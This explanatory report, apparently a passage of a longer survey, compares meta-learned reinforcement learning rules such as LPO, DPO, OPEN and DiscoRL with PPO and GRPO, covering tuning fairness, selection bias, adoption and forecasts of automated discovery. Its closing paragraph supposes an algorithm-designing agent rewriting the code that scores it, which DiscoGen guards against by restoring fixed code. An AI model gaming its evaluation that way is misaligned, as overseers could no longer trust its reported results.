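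The largest omission is probably the work that led up to the successful search. OPEN reports its compute in unusual detail, which gives some idea of how large that work can be. All the experiments for the paper took about 2.1 GPU-years, or 770 GPU-days. The OPEN optimizers for the five single tasks, the four-game set and the gridworlds took between 147 and 227 of those days. Most of the rest went into rival learned optimizers and a smaller design that the team left out of the paper. The total excludes the preliminary experiments that shaped the method, because the team could not quantify their compute. For RLDISCOVER, Li and colleagues similarly report 35 searches in their main results and 144 in their ablation study.

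If the final search made up the same share of DiscoRL's project as it did of OPEN's, the figure of three experiments per game would rise to 10 to 16, excluding any preliminary work. This is a rough guess, since the two projects differ in many ways. But DiscoRL's ablations alone required several more rounds of discovery, and the method drew on five years of work since LPG. The calculation should also include the nine researchers' time, including the time spent building a system that could run hundreds of agents in parallel and resume exactly where it stopped after a hardware failure.

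Human design also involves unreported work. Nobody seems to have published how many experiments PPO's designers ran before they settled on clipping, or how much they owed to other people's earlier failures. Without such records, we can't confirm or refute the claim that discovery took fewer resources. The claim is more convincing for the second rule, Disco103, than for the first. Once the method and software existed, the team could produce Disco103 by adding environments and running the search for another 60 hours, whereas people who want a better PPO have to come up with new ideas.

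## How strong were the baselines?

An estimate of how much compute a search saves is reliable only if the researchers compared the new rule with well-tuned PPO. Otherwise, a few dozen tuning runs for PPO might have saved as much.

### One name, many programs

PPO's objective fits on one line, but a working program requires many other decisions, such as how to initialise the networks, whether to rescale observations and when to cut off a long episode. Huang and colleagues listed 37 of these details in 2022. Engstrom and colleagues had found in 2020 that such details explained much of PPO's lead over TRPO, its trust-region predecessor. In 2021, Andrychowicz and colleagues reported on tens of thousands of agents trained with more than 50 choices varied. According to the summary in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), details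 such as the policy's initial weights could matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

The differences persist in the libraries people download. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five popular PPO programs on 56 Atari games, with the same settings and five runs per game. OpenAI's original Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat the human score in half of their runs. RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. A new rule could easily outperform RLlib or Tianshou without improving on PPO's objective.

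Even the three good programs differed significantly on nine games. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.1 million points and the other two about 0.9 million, because a default in the Atari software let Baselines' episodes run past the others' limit of 108,000 frames. With the same limit, Baselines averaged about 0.85 million. The limit explained three of the nine differences, and Hundal and colleagues could not explain the other six. When they repeated a study of DDPG, another hand-designed algorithm, with a different implementation, two of the three conclusions they checked changed.

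In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm with all its settings fixed a "fully-specified algorithm". They compare it to one subspecies of rat, and the algorithm in general to the whole species. An experiment can only test fully-specified algorithms, so a claim to have beaten "PPO" always depends on how well the tested version represents the others.

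### How much tuning changes the result

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) varied the settings of PPO, DQN and SAC on a range of tasks, with five runs for each value. The worst value came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. The most important setting also changed from task to task. For PPO, it was the learning rate on Acrobot but the clip width on Pendulum.

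PPO's clip width is the most important setting to tune when judging LPO, because it controls the term that LPO replaces. Few papers tune it, yet Eimer and colleagues found that it could determine whether PPO succeeded or failed on Brax's Ant, the task used in LPO's search. They used Stable Baselines3's PPO, so the best width for Brax's own PPO may differ. Still, a sweep over clip widths is the obvious control for a new drift function, and it needs only a handful of settings.

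Baselines described as "tuned" can also differ greatly in how carefully they were tuned. In one test, Eimer and colleagues gave three automatic tuning methods a budget of ten full training runs each to adjust 11 of PPO's settings on Acrobot. The agents' average penalty (lower is better) was 71 with the best method, 83 with random search and 305 with the worst. The best single run in a separate sweep of the settings scored 81. The best method therefore needed only ten runs to tune PPO well, but the worst left it far below its potential with the same budget.

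The largest recent study of tuning covers offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which agents learn from recorded data, so it doesn't include PPO. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Tuning changed the algorithms' ranking as well as their scores. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 combinations of settings, but the ranking took longer to settle, so a team that stops tuning when scores level off may misjudge which algorithm is best.

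The choice of tasks also affected the ranking. Omi and colleagues drew thousands of random subsets from their 57 continuous-control datasets. An algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 24% of subsets with 12 datasets and about 15% of those with 20. LPO's main comparison used a similarly small set of Brax tasks. Since the subsets were random, these results don't suggest that anyone selected favourable tasks.

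### The equal-budget objection

A search that trains thousands of agents has thousands of chances to find something that suits its task, so the natural baseline is PPO with the same number of tuning runs. LPO's search trained 21,504 agents, and each search for a single-task OPEN optimizer trained between about 22,000 and 45,000. With 21,504 runs, someone tuning PPO on Ant could test 4,300 combinations of settings five times each.

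They would probably need far fewer. If PPO behaves like the algorithms in Omi and colleagues' study, 50 combinations would give most of the gain. At five runs each, that is 250 runs, about 1% of LPO's search. A well-chosen search over a few dozen combinations would therefore address most of the objection.

The usual reply is that a discovered rule can be reused, whereas people have to tune PPO again for each task. If a user tests 50 combinations of settings once each on every new task, LPO's search took as many runs as tuning PPO for 430 tasks, but anyone who downloads the result doesn't have to repeat them. This is a good argument for a rule that works on new tasks without tuning, but a weaker one if users also have to tune the new rule. The DiscoRL team tried three learning rates for their agents on held-out benchmarks, and DPO performed poorly in MuJoCo with settings chosen for PPO.

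A second reply is that several teams put their own method at a disadvantage. Lu and colleagues, for example, kept PPO's settings for LPO and DPO. According to *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Brax's defaults were tuned on ordinary locomotion, the same kind of task as most of LPO's tests. These settings may therefore have suited PPO well, though nobody has published how many combinations Brax's developers tried.

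Borrowed settings can favour a new rule if they suit it better than they suit PPO. Suppose PPO scores 80 with a clip width of 0.3 and 95 with 0.1, while a new rule without a clip width scores 90. The new rule beats PPO at a borrowed clip width of 0.3 but loses once someone tunes PPO. Only tuning both methods can show whether the new rule is better or PPO was poorly tuned.

Tuning can also be hard to separate from discovery. Giving PPO different clip widths for good and bad actions, or shrinking the widths during training, could count as either. Program searches constantly do both, because they can rewrite a constant as easily as a formula. A fair control for RLDISCOVER would put about 230 combinations of PPO settings through the same three levels of testing as the 230 evolved programs. This would use about the same number of training runs and show how much of the gain required new code.

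### Who tuned what

The table compares the main discovered methods with the hand-designed algorithms they were meant to improve on. The third column shows how many settings the researchers tried for the baseline.

| Method | Who chose the baseline's settings | Combinations tried | Tuning of the new method | Final runs per task | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO, DPO | Brax's developers; LPO's team for MinAtar | Not given | None; reused PPO's settings | 10 | Other Brax tasks, MinAtar |
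| OPEN | OPEN's team, mostly for each task | Not given; 4 or 8 runs each | None after the search | 16 to 64 | Gridworlds, mazes, Craftax-Classic |
| Disco57, Disco103 | Mostly the authors of earlier publications | Varies | 3 learning rates on held-out benchmarks | 2 on Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban; for Disco57 also ProcGen and DMLab-30 |
| RLDISCOVER | Its own team | One fixed setup | The search could rewrite constants | 3 on most tasks | 8 tasks for each of four SAC programs |
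| VM-AV-GRPO | Its own team | One fixed setup | The search could rewrite constants | 1 | None |

OPEN has the best-documented baseline, because Goldie and colleagues published the ranges they searched and the values they chose. Tuning only the optimizer isolates the optimizer's effect but doesn't show how well a fully tuned PPO could perform.

RLDISCOVER and VM-AV-GRPO guard least against a poor baseline, because their searches could adjust the new programs in many ways while the original stayed fixed. Restarting RLDISCOVER's SAC search from stronger open-source code removed most of the median gain. This is the table's only direct measurement of how much a better starting program matters.

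DiscoRL's published baselines came from teams that had a strong incentive to tune their own algorithms well, but a fair comparison with PPO still requires a PPO run in DiscoRL's setup.

### Picking a lucky winner

Training with the same program gives different scores from run to run, because the initial weights and the agent's experience vary with the random seed. A search tests many programs and keeps the highest-scoring one, which tends to be a good program that also had lucky seeds.

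Suppose that every candidate has a true average of 100, the same as the baseline, and that luck changes each run by a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the score the winner can be expected to show, assuming normally distributed luck:

| Candidates | One run each | Average of five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 112 | 105 |
| 10 | 115 | 107 |
| 100 | 125 | 111 |

The search over 100 candidates, with one run each, shows an apparent 25% improvement even though no candidate is better than the baseline. Running each candidate five times reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

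Candidates usually do differ in quality. If their true averages vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the best score from 100 candidates, each run once, will be about 128 on average, but the candidate that produced it will have a true average of only about 106. The real improvement is then about 6%, although it appears to be 28%. Rerunning the winner with seeds that weren't used to select it would reveal the difference.

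This affects how to read two of the program searches. The POISE search, which produced VM-AV-GRPO, chose it from 63 variants with one reported score each. In RLDISCOVER, Li and colleagues trained five finalists three times each, and reported the winner's score from the same three runs. On Hopper, starting from open-source SAC code, the winner gained 472 points, with a standard deviation of 520 between its runs. If all five finalists had been equally good and equally variable, choosing the best would have added about

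1.16 × 520 / √3 ≈ 350 points

The factor 1.16 is the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution. Luck could therefore account for about three-quarters of the gain on Hopper. On Ant, by the same calculation, it could account for only 163 of the 1,114 points gained. These estimates are rough because three runs are too few to measure the variation well.

LPO and OPEN are less exposed to lucky selection, because evolution strategies combine information from all the variants in a generation instead of keeping the best scorer. Goldie and colleagues saved a version of OPEN every 24 generations on most tasks, which gave them about 15 to 30 versions to choose from, but they chose using a small validation set before running the final tests.

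PPO's score is also too high if researchers try 100 combinations of settings and report the best run. Eimer and colleagues found that some settings work well only on the seeds used for tuning, and they recommend keeping separate seeds for the final test. A comparison can favor either algorithm, depending on which one had more runs to select from.

### How many runs are enough

Averages can also mislead when a few runs score far above the rest. If eight runs score 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 90, the mean is 14.6, although seven of them scored 6 or less. The interquartile mean, which is used for DiscoRL's Atari score, leaves out the two lowest and two highest of these scores and averages the remaining four, giving 4. Agarwal and colleagues recommended this measure in 2021, along with intervals that show its uncertainty. The individual scores are still worth publishing because the interquartile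 mean ignores the extremes.

The usual interval comes from the stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program randomly draws as many scores as there were runs, with repeats allowed, then computes the interquartile mean over all the games. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Because the games are pooled, a few runs of each can be enough. Hundal and colleagues ran each PPO program five times on each of 56 games, which gave 280 scores per program.

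A single task needs many more runs. If the scores of two algorithms both have a standard deviation σ, and their true averages differ by d, the number of runs needed for each is about

n = 16 · (σ / d)²

If scores vary by 20% between runs and the new algorithm is truly 10% better, each algorithm needs about 64 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (Vinitsky, 2026) cites Patterson and colleagues' warning that even 50 seeds may be too few. LPO used ten runs per task, which can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, and RLDISCOVER used three, which raises that threshold to well over two standard deviations.

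More seeds won't make up for poor tuning, though. In Omi and colleagues' study, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. So it makes sense to use most of the early runs to try different settings and most of the later ones to repeat the best few with more seeds.

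None of these intervals includes the variation between meta-training runs. For example, OPEN's 64 gridworld test runs all used an optimizer from the same meta-training run. This hardly matters to a practitioner who downloads a finished rule, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how reliably meta-training finds a good one.

### What careful engineering got out of PPO in 2026

The baselines have also kept improving. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) reported that PPO reached 90% of the maximum reward on Craftax-Classic after a billion steps, which took under an hour on one GPU. Goldie and colleagues tested OPEN on the same game with agents trained for 30 million steps, 3% as many. A rule that learns faster early on could still be useful on this game, but it has little room to improve on PPO's score after a billion steps.

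The full version of Craftax is much harder. An agent has to gather resources, make armour, learn spells and fight its way down a dungeon to a final boss, and an episode can last 100,000 steps. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) reported a PPO agent with a total return of 162, or 71% of the maximum. The agent trained from scratch for 20 billion steps. Its network had 14 million parameters and included an LSTM, so it could remember earlier events.

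To measure the difficulty, Cornelisse also ran an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps. It entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of episodes, and 53 of the game's 67 achievements appeared to be out of reach without learning. The trained agent reached the dungeon's sixth level. The 71% figure describes one agent, and the network, the memory and the amount of experience all contributed to it in unknown proportions. But PPO's update rule did not prevent the agent from getting that far.

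Twenty billion steps is a lot of experience for one agent, but LPO's search used about 32 times that amount, and the search for Disco57 used 1.7 times that amount to reach its best rule. The same experience could be used to tune PPO or to train it for longer with a larger network.

Longer runs help only if PPO keeps learning. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues trained PPO on Kinetix, a collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles, where an earlier PPO baseline had stopped improving after about five billion steps. They collected experience from more parallel copies of the environment and took more optimization steps on each batch, keeping the learning rate and minibatch size fixed. PPO then kept improving long after the baseline had stalled. A researcher who tested a new rule against the stalled baseline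 could have credited the rule with fixing a problem that changing PPO's settings also fixes.

### A fair comparison

Eimer and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues both recommend choosing settings in one set of runs and testing them in another. Adapted to discovered algorithms, a fair protocol would look like this:

1. Put the new rule and PPO in the same program, with the same network and amount of experience. Check first that this version of PPO matches the scores of a trusted implementation.
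2. Fix the test tasks before the search begins. Include a second simulator or codebase, since a rule can fit the details of the first.
3. Give both algorithms the same number of tuning runs on each task, and include PPO's clip width. If the best value is at the edge of its range, widen the range and continue.
4. Run the chosen versions again with new seeds, and report only these scores, with intervals.
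5. Report a separate comparison without tuning on the new tasks, since avoiding that work is a large part of what a reusable rule offers.
6. Repeat the search itself at least a few times, and report every resulting rule.

Repeating a search is the most demanding step, and most laboratories may be unable to do it for DiscoRL. The other steps are feasible in a fast simulator. Comparing two algorithms on ten tasks would take 3,600 training runs if each algorithm had, on each task, three runs for each of 50 combinations of settings and 30 final runs. At the speed of LPO's search on Ant, these would take about 32 GPU-hours, a sixth of the time the search took.

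## What practitioners use in 2026

Practitioners have replaced PPO mainly with other hand-designed algorithms. GRPO and its descendants have replaced it in much of the reasoning training for language models, while PPO still seems to be the usual choice in robotics and games. A few research libraries include meta-learned rules, but nobody seems to have announced a product or a well-known model trained with one.

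### How GRPO differs from PPO

When PPO trains a language model, every token is an action, and the critic predicts at each token how good the finished answer will be. The critic is usually about as large as the model (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026, *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*). GRPO drops the critic and compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. It keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, but moves the penalty for straying from a reference model from the reward to the loss.

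Without a critic, all tokens in an answer get the same advantage. If a 2,000-token solution goes wrong in its last line, GRPO lowers the probability of the whole solution, including the correct steps. An accurate critic's predictions would fall only where the mistake occurs, so the earlier tokens would receive little of the penalty.

Carrino and colleagues tested whether GRPO needs the ratio and clipping it inherited from PPO. They trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 school mathematics problems, with and without both parts. Without them, the models' averages on five English-language benchmarks rose slightly, from 25.6 to 26.5, from 37.3 to 38.3 and from 20.1 to 20.2. On two Chinese benchmarks, two of the models gained almost 4 points and the third lost 3.5. Removing the negative advantages did more harm, lowering the smallest model's English average to 17.0, below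 its 19.8 before training.

The models are small and each method has only one reported score, but the result makes sense. Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after collecting a batch, because r equals 1. If a run takes only one or two steps per batch, a better drift function can't help much. LPO's gains came from PPO programs that reuse each batch many times.

### GRPO's successors

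Shen and colleagues sort GRPO's many variants by whether they change how sampled answers enter the update, how rewards become advantages, or both. The second kind can be a very small edit. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and MaxRL divides by the average instead. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer in a group of eight gets these advantages:

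| Right answers in the group | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 | 7.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

MaxRL puts far more weight on problems that the model rarely solves.

Other variants change the clipping. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio to encourage exploration, so the probability of a good action can rise further before clipping than that of a bad action can fall. LPO's search on Ant found the same asymmetry earlier. Instead of one ratio per token, GSPO computes one for the whole answer, as a geometric mean over its tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the settings for reproducing GSPO, including clip widths of 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. These widths can be hundreds of times narrower than PPO's 0.2 because averaging over a long answer keeps the ratio close to 1.

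### What the open libraries run by default

Users of TRL, a widely used library for training language models, can switch from GRPO to GSPO by changing a few settings. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* starts new users on a GRPO script for mathematics problems. *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, by Zeng, Fu and colleagues, is documentation for the AReaL library that presents PPO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and several other hand-designed algorithms as one family with the same basic objective.

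The startup Prime Intellect's library, prime-rl, shows how far a current default has moved from PPO. According to Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, it computes advantages with GRPO but uses a different loss, Importance Policy Optimization (IPO). If μ is the probability that the model gave a token when it wrote the answer, and π is the probability now, the loss for that token is

−[ |π − μ| ≤ 0.1 ] · A · π/μ + 0.001 · log²(π/μ)

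The square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. PPO limits the ratio of the two probabilities, whereas IPO limits their difference. If a good token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio is 2, so PPO stops raising it, but IPO continues because the difference is only 0.001. If another token goes from 0.60 to 0.71, PPO continues because the ratio is only 1.18, but IPO drops the token because the difference is 0.11.

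Prime Intellect chose IPO even though it also drops PPO's one-sided correction. When a bad token has become much more likely, PPO pushes its probability back down, but in IPO only the small second term does this. The guarantee that Kuba and colleagues proved for PPO and LPO also doesn't cover IPO, because IPO's mask can be negative when written as a drift function.

Prime Intellect's older documentation lists a different default loss, AIPO, so the company has been willing to replace this part of the algorithm. In a post about the library, Prime Intellect calls the loss more a systems question than an algorithms question. In prime-rl, the model generates new answers while the trainer is still learning from earlier ones, so the loss always has to work with answers from a slightly outdated policy.

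A user can also supply a different loss. The documentation's example implements PPO's clipping in about a dozen lines of Python, and DPO's two formulas would fit in the same place.

### What the laboratories disclose

DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, and Zeng and colleagues link GSPO to Alibaba's Qwen3. Wolfe writes in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that PPO remains more common for training with human feedback, while GRPO is usual where a program can check the answer. Carrino and colleagues name Claude 3, Gemini and GPT-4, all now years old, as models trained with human feedback, a process that typically uses PPO. The update rules behind the strongest models of late 2026 do not seem to be public, so a laboratory could be using a discovered rule without outsiders knowing.

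### PPO against GRPO in more than 1,200 runs

GRPO's popularity doesn't show whether dropping the critic improves training. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, November 2026) compared training with and without a critic in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective, which ignores tokens whose ratio is outside the range 0.5 to 5. "PPO" in this study therefore means training with a critic, and the comparison doesn't test PPO's clipping.

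The simple tasks were balancing a pendulum and making the HalfCheetah robot run, in episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps. The language models were a 3-billion-parameter model answering mathematics problems and a 4-billion-parameter agent working in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of episodes or answers used for each update) and how heavily PPO relied on its critic. When PPO relied heavily on the critic, the actual result of a long episode could have a weight of just 0.005% in the advantage of the first action, compared with at least about half when it relied on the critic lightly.

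The table shows when GRPO caught up:

| Task | Against PPO with heavy reliance on the critic | Against PPO with light reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from batch size 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
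| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | Tied at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tied at 4,096 |
| Terminal agent | Not tested | Tied at 2,048 |

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how well each method's gradient points in the right direction. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the expected match for a batch of size B is about

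c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here c is the match the method would reach with unlimited data, and ν measures its noise. A critic reduces ν, but its errors also lower c, and a larger batch can't correct those errors. In an example with invented values, PPO has c = 0.7 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 4,000. At a batch size of 128, PPO's match is 0.32 and GRPO's is 0.16. At 16,384, PPO's is 0.69 and GRPO's is 0.81. They are equal at a batch size of about 4,860.

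The formula predicted the measured matches on HalfCheetah with a median error of 0.003. GRPO's noise there rose from 144 with 5-step episodes to 4,032 with 200-step episodes, which fits its slower progress on long tasks. Wei and colleagues measured these only on the two simple tasks, so the explanation is less certain for language models.

On the terminal tasks, both versions of PPO beat GRPO at batch sizes of 128 and 512, by up to 5.9 points. PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512, using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At a batch size of 2,048, all methods finished within 0.6 points of one another, and GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

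Several experimental choices affect how far these results generalize. The critics were stronger than usual because they were given a reference solution or the hidden tests that graded the agent, and because Wei and colleagues pretrained them for the language model tasks. PPO with an ordinary critic might do worse. All runs on a task made the same number of updates, so runs with large batches used far more experience. Each terminal result comes from one training run.

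Still, whether PPO or GRPO performs better depends on a setting that many comparisons hold fixed. A machine-found variant of GRPO, such as those from POISE, would have to win at several batch sizes and task lengths before anyone could call it better in general.

### Robotics and games

PPO has been replaced less in robotics than elsewhere. Vinitsky counts the field among PPO's established successes. As of 2025, two common simulation toolkits, NVIDIA's Isaac Lab and Google DeepMind's MuJoCo Playground, included ready-made PPO configurations, as Brax does. Toolkit defaults indicate what a newcomer runs first, but a robotics company may train its products with something else and never publish it.

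Fast simulation helps explain the preference for PPO. SAC usually learned more than PPO from a million steps in RLDISCOVER's tests, but that advantage matters less when a simulator such as Brax can generate millions of steps in seconds.

The same reasoning applies to games. PufferLib, an open-source library, provides very fast environments written in C, and as of 2025 its trainer was a modified PPO. Vinitsky considers the library a good fit for methods like PPO that learn only from fresh experience, and notes that such benchmarks favor algorithms limited by the supply of environment steps. The strong recent results on Craftax and Kinetix also came from PPO with more experience and better settings.

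### Discovered rules in use

At least one maintained library includes DPO. Stoix, a research library for reinforcement learning in JAX, Google's numerical computing framework, offers it alongside PPO, SAC and MuZero, according to the library's description on the software index ecosyste.ms. In 2025, ecosyste.ms listed 346 stars (bookmarks) and 37 forks (copies that someone can modify) for Stoix. These counts cover the whole library, so they don't measure how many users choose DPO over PPO.

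Google DeepMind's code for DiscoRL had 370 stars, 26 forks and one open issue in early December 2025, about six weeks after the *Nature* paper. The team says in the code's description that it won't actively maintain it. The release is minimal and includes only two environments, both versions of Catch, so users have to build any others. The counts are a year old and may have grown, but there is little sign of a community forming around the code.

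The developer asystemoffields ported Disco103 from JAX to PyTorch to try it on language models, since most of that work uses PyTorch, according to the forum post *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*. In April 2026, the port, *disco-torch*, had nine stars and no forks. No results on language models seem to have followed, and the rule's very large per-token outputs would be a serious obstacle.

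Most published outside work on Disco103 studies the rule itself. Luo's audit and Gaspard's GREMLIN experiment both used the rule for research, but neither researcher adopted it to solve a separate problem.

DiscoRL's inventors might use the idea commercially themselves. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that David Silver and Junhyuk Oh, who both co-wrote the *Nature* paper, are now at a startup valued at $5 billion. The company aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. As far as is publicly known, it has not released anything trained with a discovered rule.

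Part of the reason for the low uptake is that researchers have tested discovered rules in different places from those where PPO and GRPO do most of their work:

| Area | Usual choice | Tests of discovered rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models | GRPO and its successors; PPO for human feedback | Learned or machine-written changes to GRPO, in research experiments |
| Robotics | PPO | LPO, DPO, OPEN and RLDISCOVER's programs, in simulation |
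| Games | PPO, among others | All the main methods |

The tests that Oh and colleagues list for DiscoRL are all games or game-like environments, and the rule can't handle the continuous actions that much of robotics requires. DPO can handle them, but its main evidence comes from the Brax physics simulator. Neither rule seems to have a published test on a physical robot.

### Why PPO persists

Vinitsky argued in August 2026 that better algorithms than PPO exist, but that the field has no agreed way to recognise them. Few people care about Atari scores for their own sake. Reporting them implies that the improvement will carry over to the problem a reader has in mind, which the researchers have never seen. Reinforcement learning has no benchmark like computer vision's ImageNet, which was close enough to real applications for a win to be convincing. Readers therefore take the central idea from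 a paper and ignore its numbers.

PPO has worked in games, robotics and language models, so people have reason to expect it to work on the next problem. Vinitsky argues that a new method joins the standard toolbox when it arrives with a breakthrough, even if it would perform worse on other problems. Examples include GRPO and the tree search used in game-playing systems. As a remedy, Vinitsky proposes testing algorithms on a very large number of environments and combining the results under an agreed ranking rule, but concedes that these environments would still be stand-ins for the problems people care about.

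If convenience alone explained GRPO's spread, it should have come sooner, because the algorithm's memory savings were available from February 2024, when DeepSeek published it. After R1 appeared in January 2025, Nathan Lambert called GRPO the most popular algorithm of the moment in Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* and credited DeepSeek's results with starting the shift. However, R1 also made many more people want to train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which GRPO suits particularly well. Wei and colleagues report that the open-source community also gave up critics for practical reasons, including memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates.

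The effort of switching is enough to explain why practitioners haven't moved to DiscoRL. Even someone fully convinced by the *Nature* results might decide that rebuilding an agent around unmaintained code isn't worth it. Effort doesn't explain why they haven't moved to DPO, which is a two-line change to PPO and has been public since 2022.

Opacity cannot be the main obstacle either, because neither Disco103, which is hard to interpret, nor DPO, which is easy to read, has spread widely. Opacity may still matter to an engineer whose training run has failed.

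Of the rival explanations for why people keep using PPO instead of DPO, the hardest to dismiss is that DPO's benefit is too small or too unreliable. DPO has beaten PPO mainly in its inventors' own tests, and its one reported trial in another simulator and codebase went badly, so people who keep using PPO may be reading the evidence correctly. Vinitsky assumes that better algorithms exist, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no single ranking, at least between PPO and GRPO. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026) acknowledge that many alternatives have outperformed PPO on standard benchmarks, but still conclude that PPO is enough. They trace its instability to a brittle coupling inside the algorithm, so if they are right, practitioners could repair PPO instead of replacing it.

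Loss functions in language model training change quickly, which a theory of stagnation doesn't easily explain. Prime Intellect changed its default without waiting years for a consensus, and TRL's users can try GSPO in minutes. Vinitsky's own reasoning suggests this area might be different because a team training a language model can often test a new loss on a smaller version of the run it cares about, so it doesn't have to guess whether a win on Atari will transfer. Researchers have had few chances to test discovered rules this way, but they could easily test a drift function or advantage formula found by a search, using the custom-loss option in a library such as prime-rl.

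## What the record implies for forecasts of automated algorithm discovery

Discussions of automated discovery often treat three forecasts as one. The benchmark forecast is that machines will find algorithms that outscore hand-designed ones on standard tests. The adoption forecast is that practitioners will switch to those algorithms. The acceleration forecast is that the switch will speed up AI progress as a whole.

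Automated discovery of a better algorithm, wide adoption of a new algorithm, and faster AI progress can each happen without the others. LPO, which was meta-learned, beat PPO in Brax, but few people adopted it. GRPO spread quickly even though people designed it. AI progress could also speed up without a new update rule, for instance if language models did most of the programming at the leading laboratories.

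The experiments on discovered rules mainly test the forecast that such rules will beat hand-designed ones on benchmarks. That has already happened in a limited form, since DiscoRL beat every published hand-designed rule on the games it learned from. The experiments also provide some evidence about adoption, most of it discouraging, but almost none about acceleration, because nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much faster a laboratory progresses with a discovered rule.

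Luo connects the two subjects by arguing that a system that improves itself through reinforcement learning depends on its update rule, so a poor rule would hold back everything built on it. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a better rule would help. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 40% of the compute for training a language model, and a discovered rule does the same job with 20% less. The whole run then needs 8% less compute, which is equivalent to having about 1.09 times as much (1/0.92). If better algorithms and more hardware together normally multiply effective compute by ten each year, the rule is equivalent to about 13 days of ordinary progress.

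These figures are invented, and a rule that let models learn things no amount of PPO training could teach them would be far more valuable. But the gain in the example comes only once. For progress to stay faster, a laboratory would have to keep making such discoveries at a higher rate than its researchers would have on their own.

### The optimistic and cautious readings

On the DiscoRL project page, Oh and colleagues base their optimism on scaling. The rules they discovered improved as they added more experience and more varied and complex environments, and the rules also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those used in discovery. They conclude that the design of reinforcement learning algorithms "may, in the future, be led by automated methods" that make good use of data and compute. On this view, Disco103 has flaws because it is an early product of the method. A later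 search could use ten times as many environments, but nobody knows how to increase the inventiveness of human designers by a similar amount.

There is a similar result for language models. With DiscoGen, their generator of algorithm discovery tasks, Goldie and colleagues tuned the instructions given to an agent that designs algorithms. Instructions developed over a wider range of tasks worked better, even in areas of machine learning that the tuning had left out. Tasks are also easy to produce in bulk. For an area with m replaceable parts, d datasets and b versions of the underlying program, DiscoGen can generate

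2 · 3 · b · (2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

different tasks. The 2 stands for starting from empty functions or working code, and the 3 for aiming at a better score, less energy or less time. The first bracket counts the ways to choose which parts the agent writes. The second counts the ways to use each dataset for the search, for the hidden test or not at all, with at least one dataset in each role. Six parts, four datasets and two versions already give 37,800 tasks. The compute to run them is a tighter limit than the supply.

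One reason for caution is that RLDISCOVER's median gain on SAC fell from about 20% to under 3% when the search began with stronger code. People also still choose what the search can change. DiscoGen's designers fix most of the program, and the system overwrites any edits to the fixed parts before the final test, because an agent that could rewrite everything could also rewrite the code that scores it. More freedom has not always led to more invention either. According to Goldie and colleagues, agents that started from complete programs in an earlier benchmark, MLGym, ended up tuning settings.

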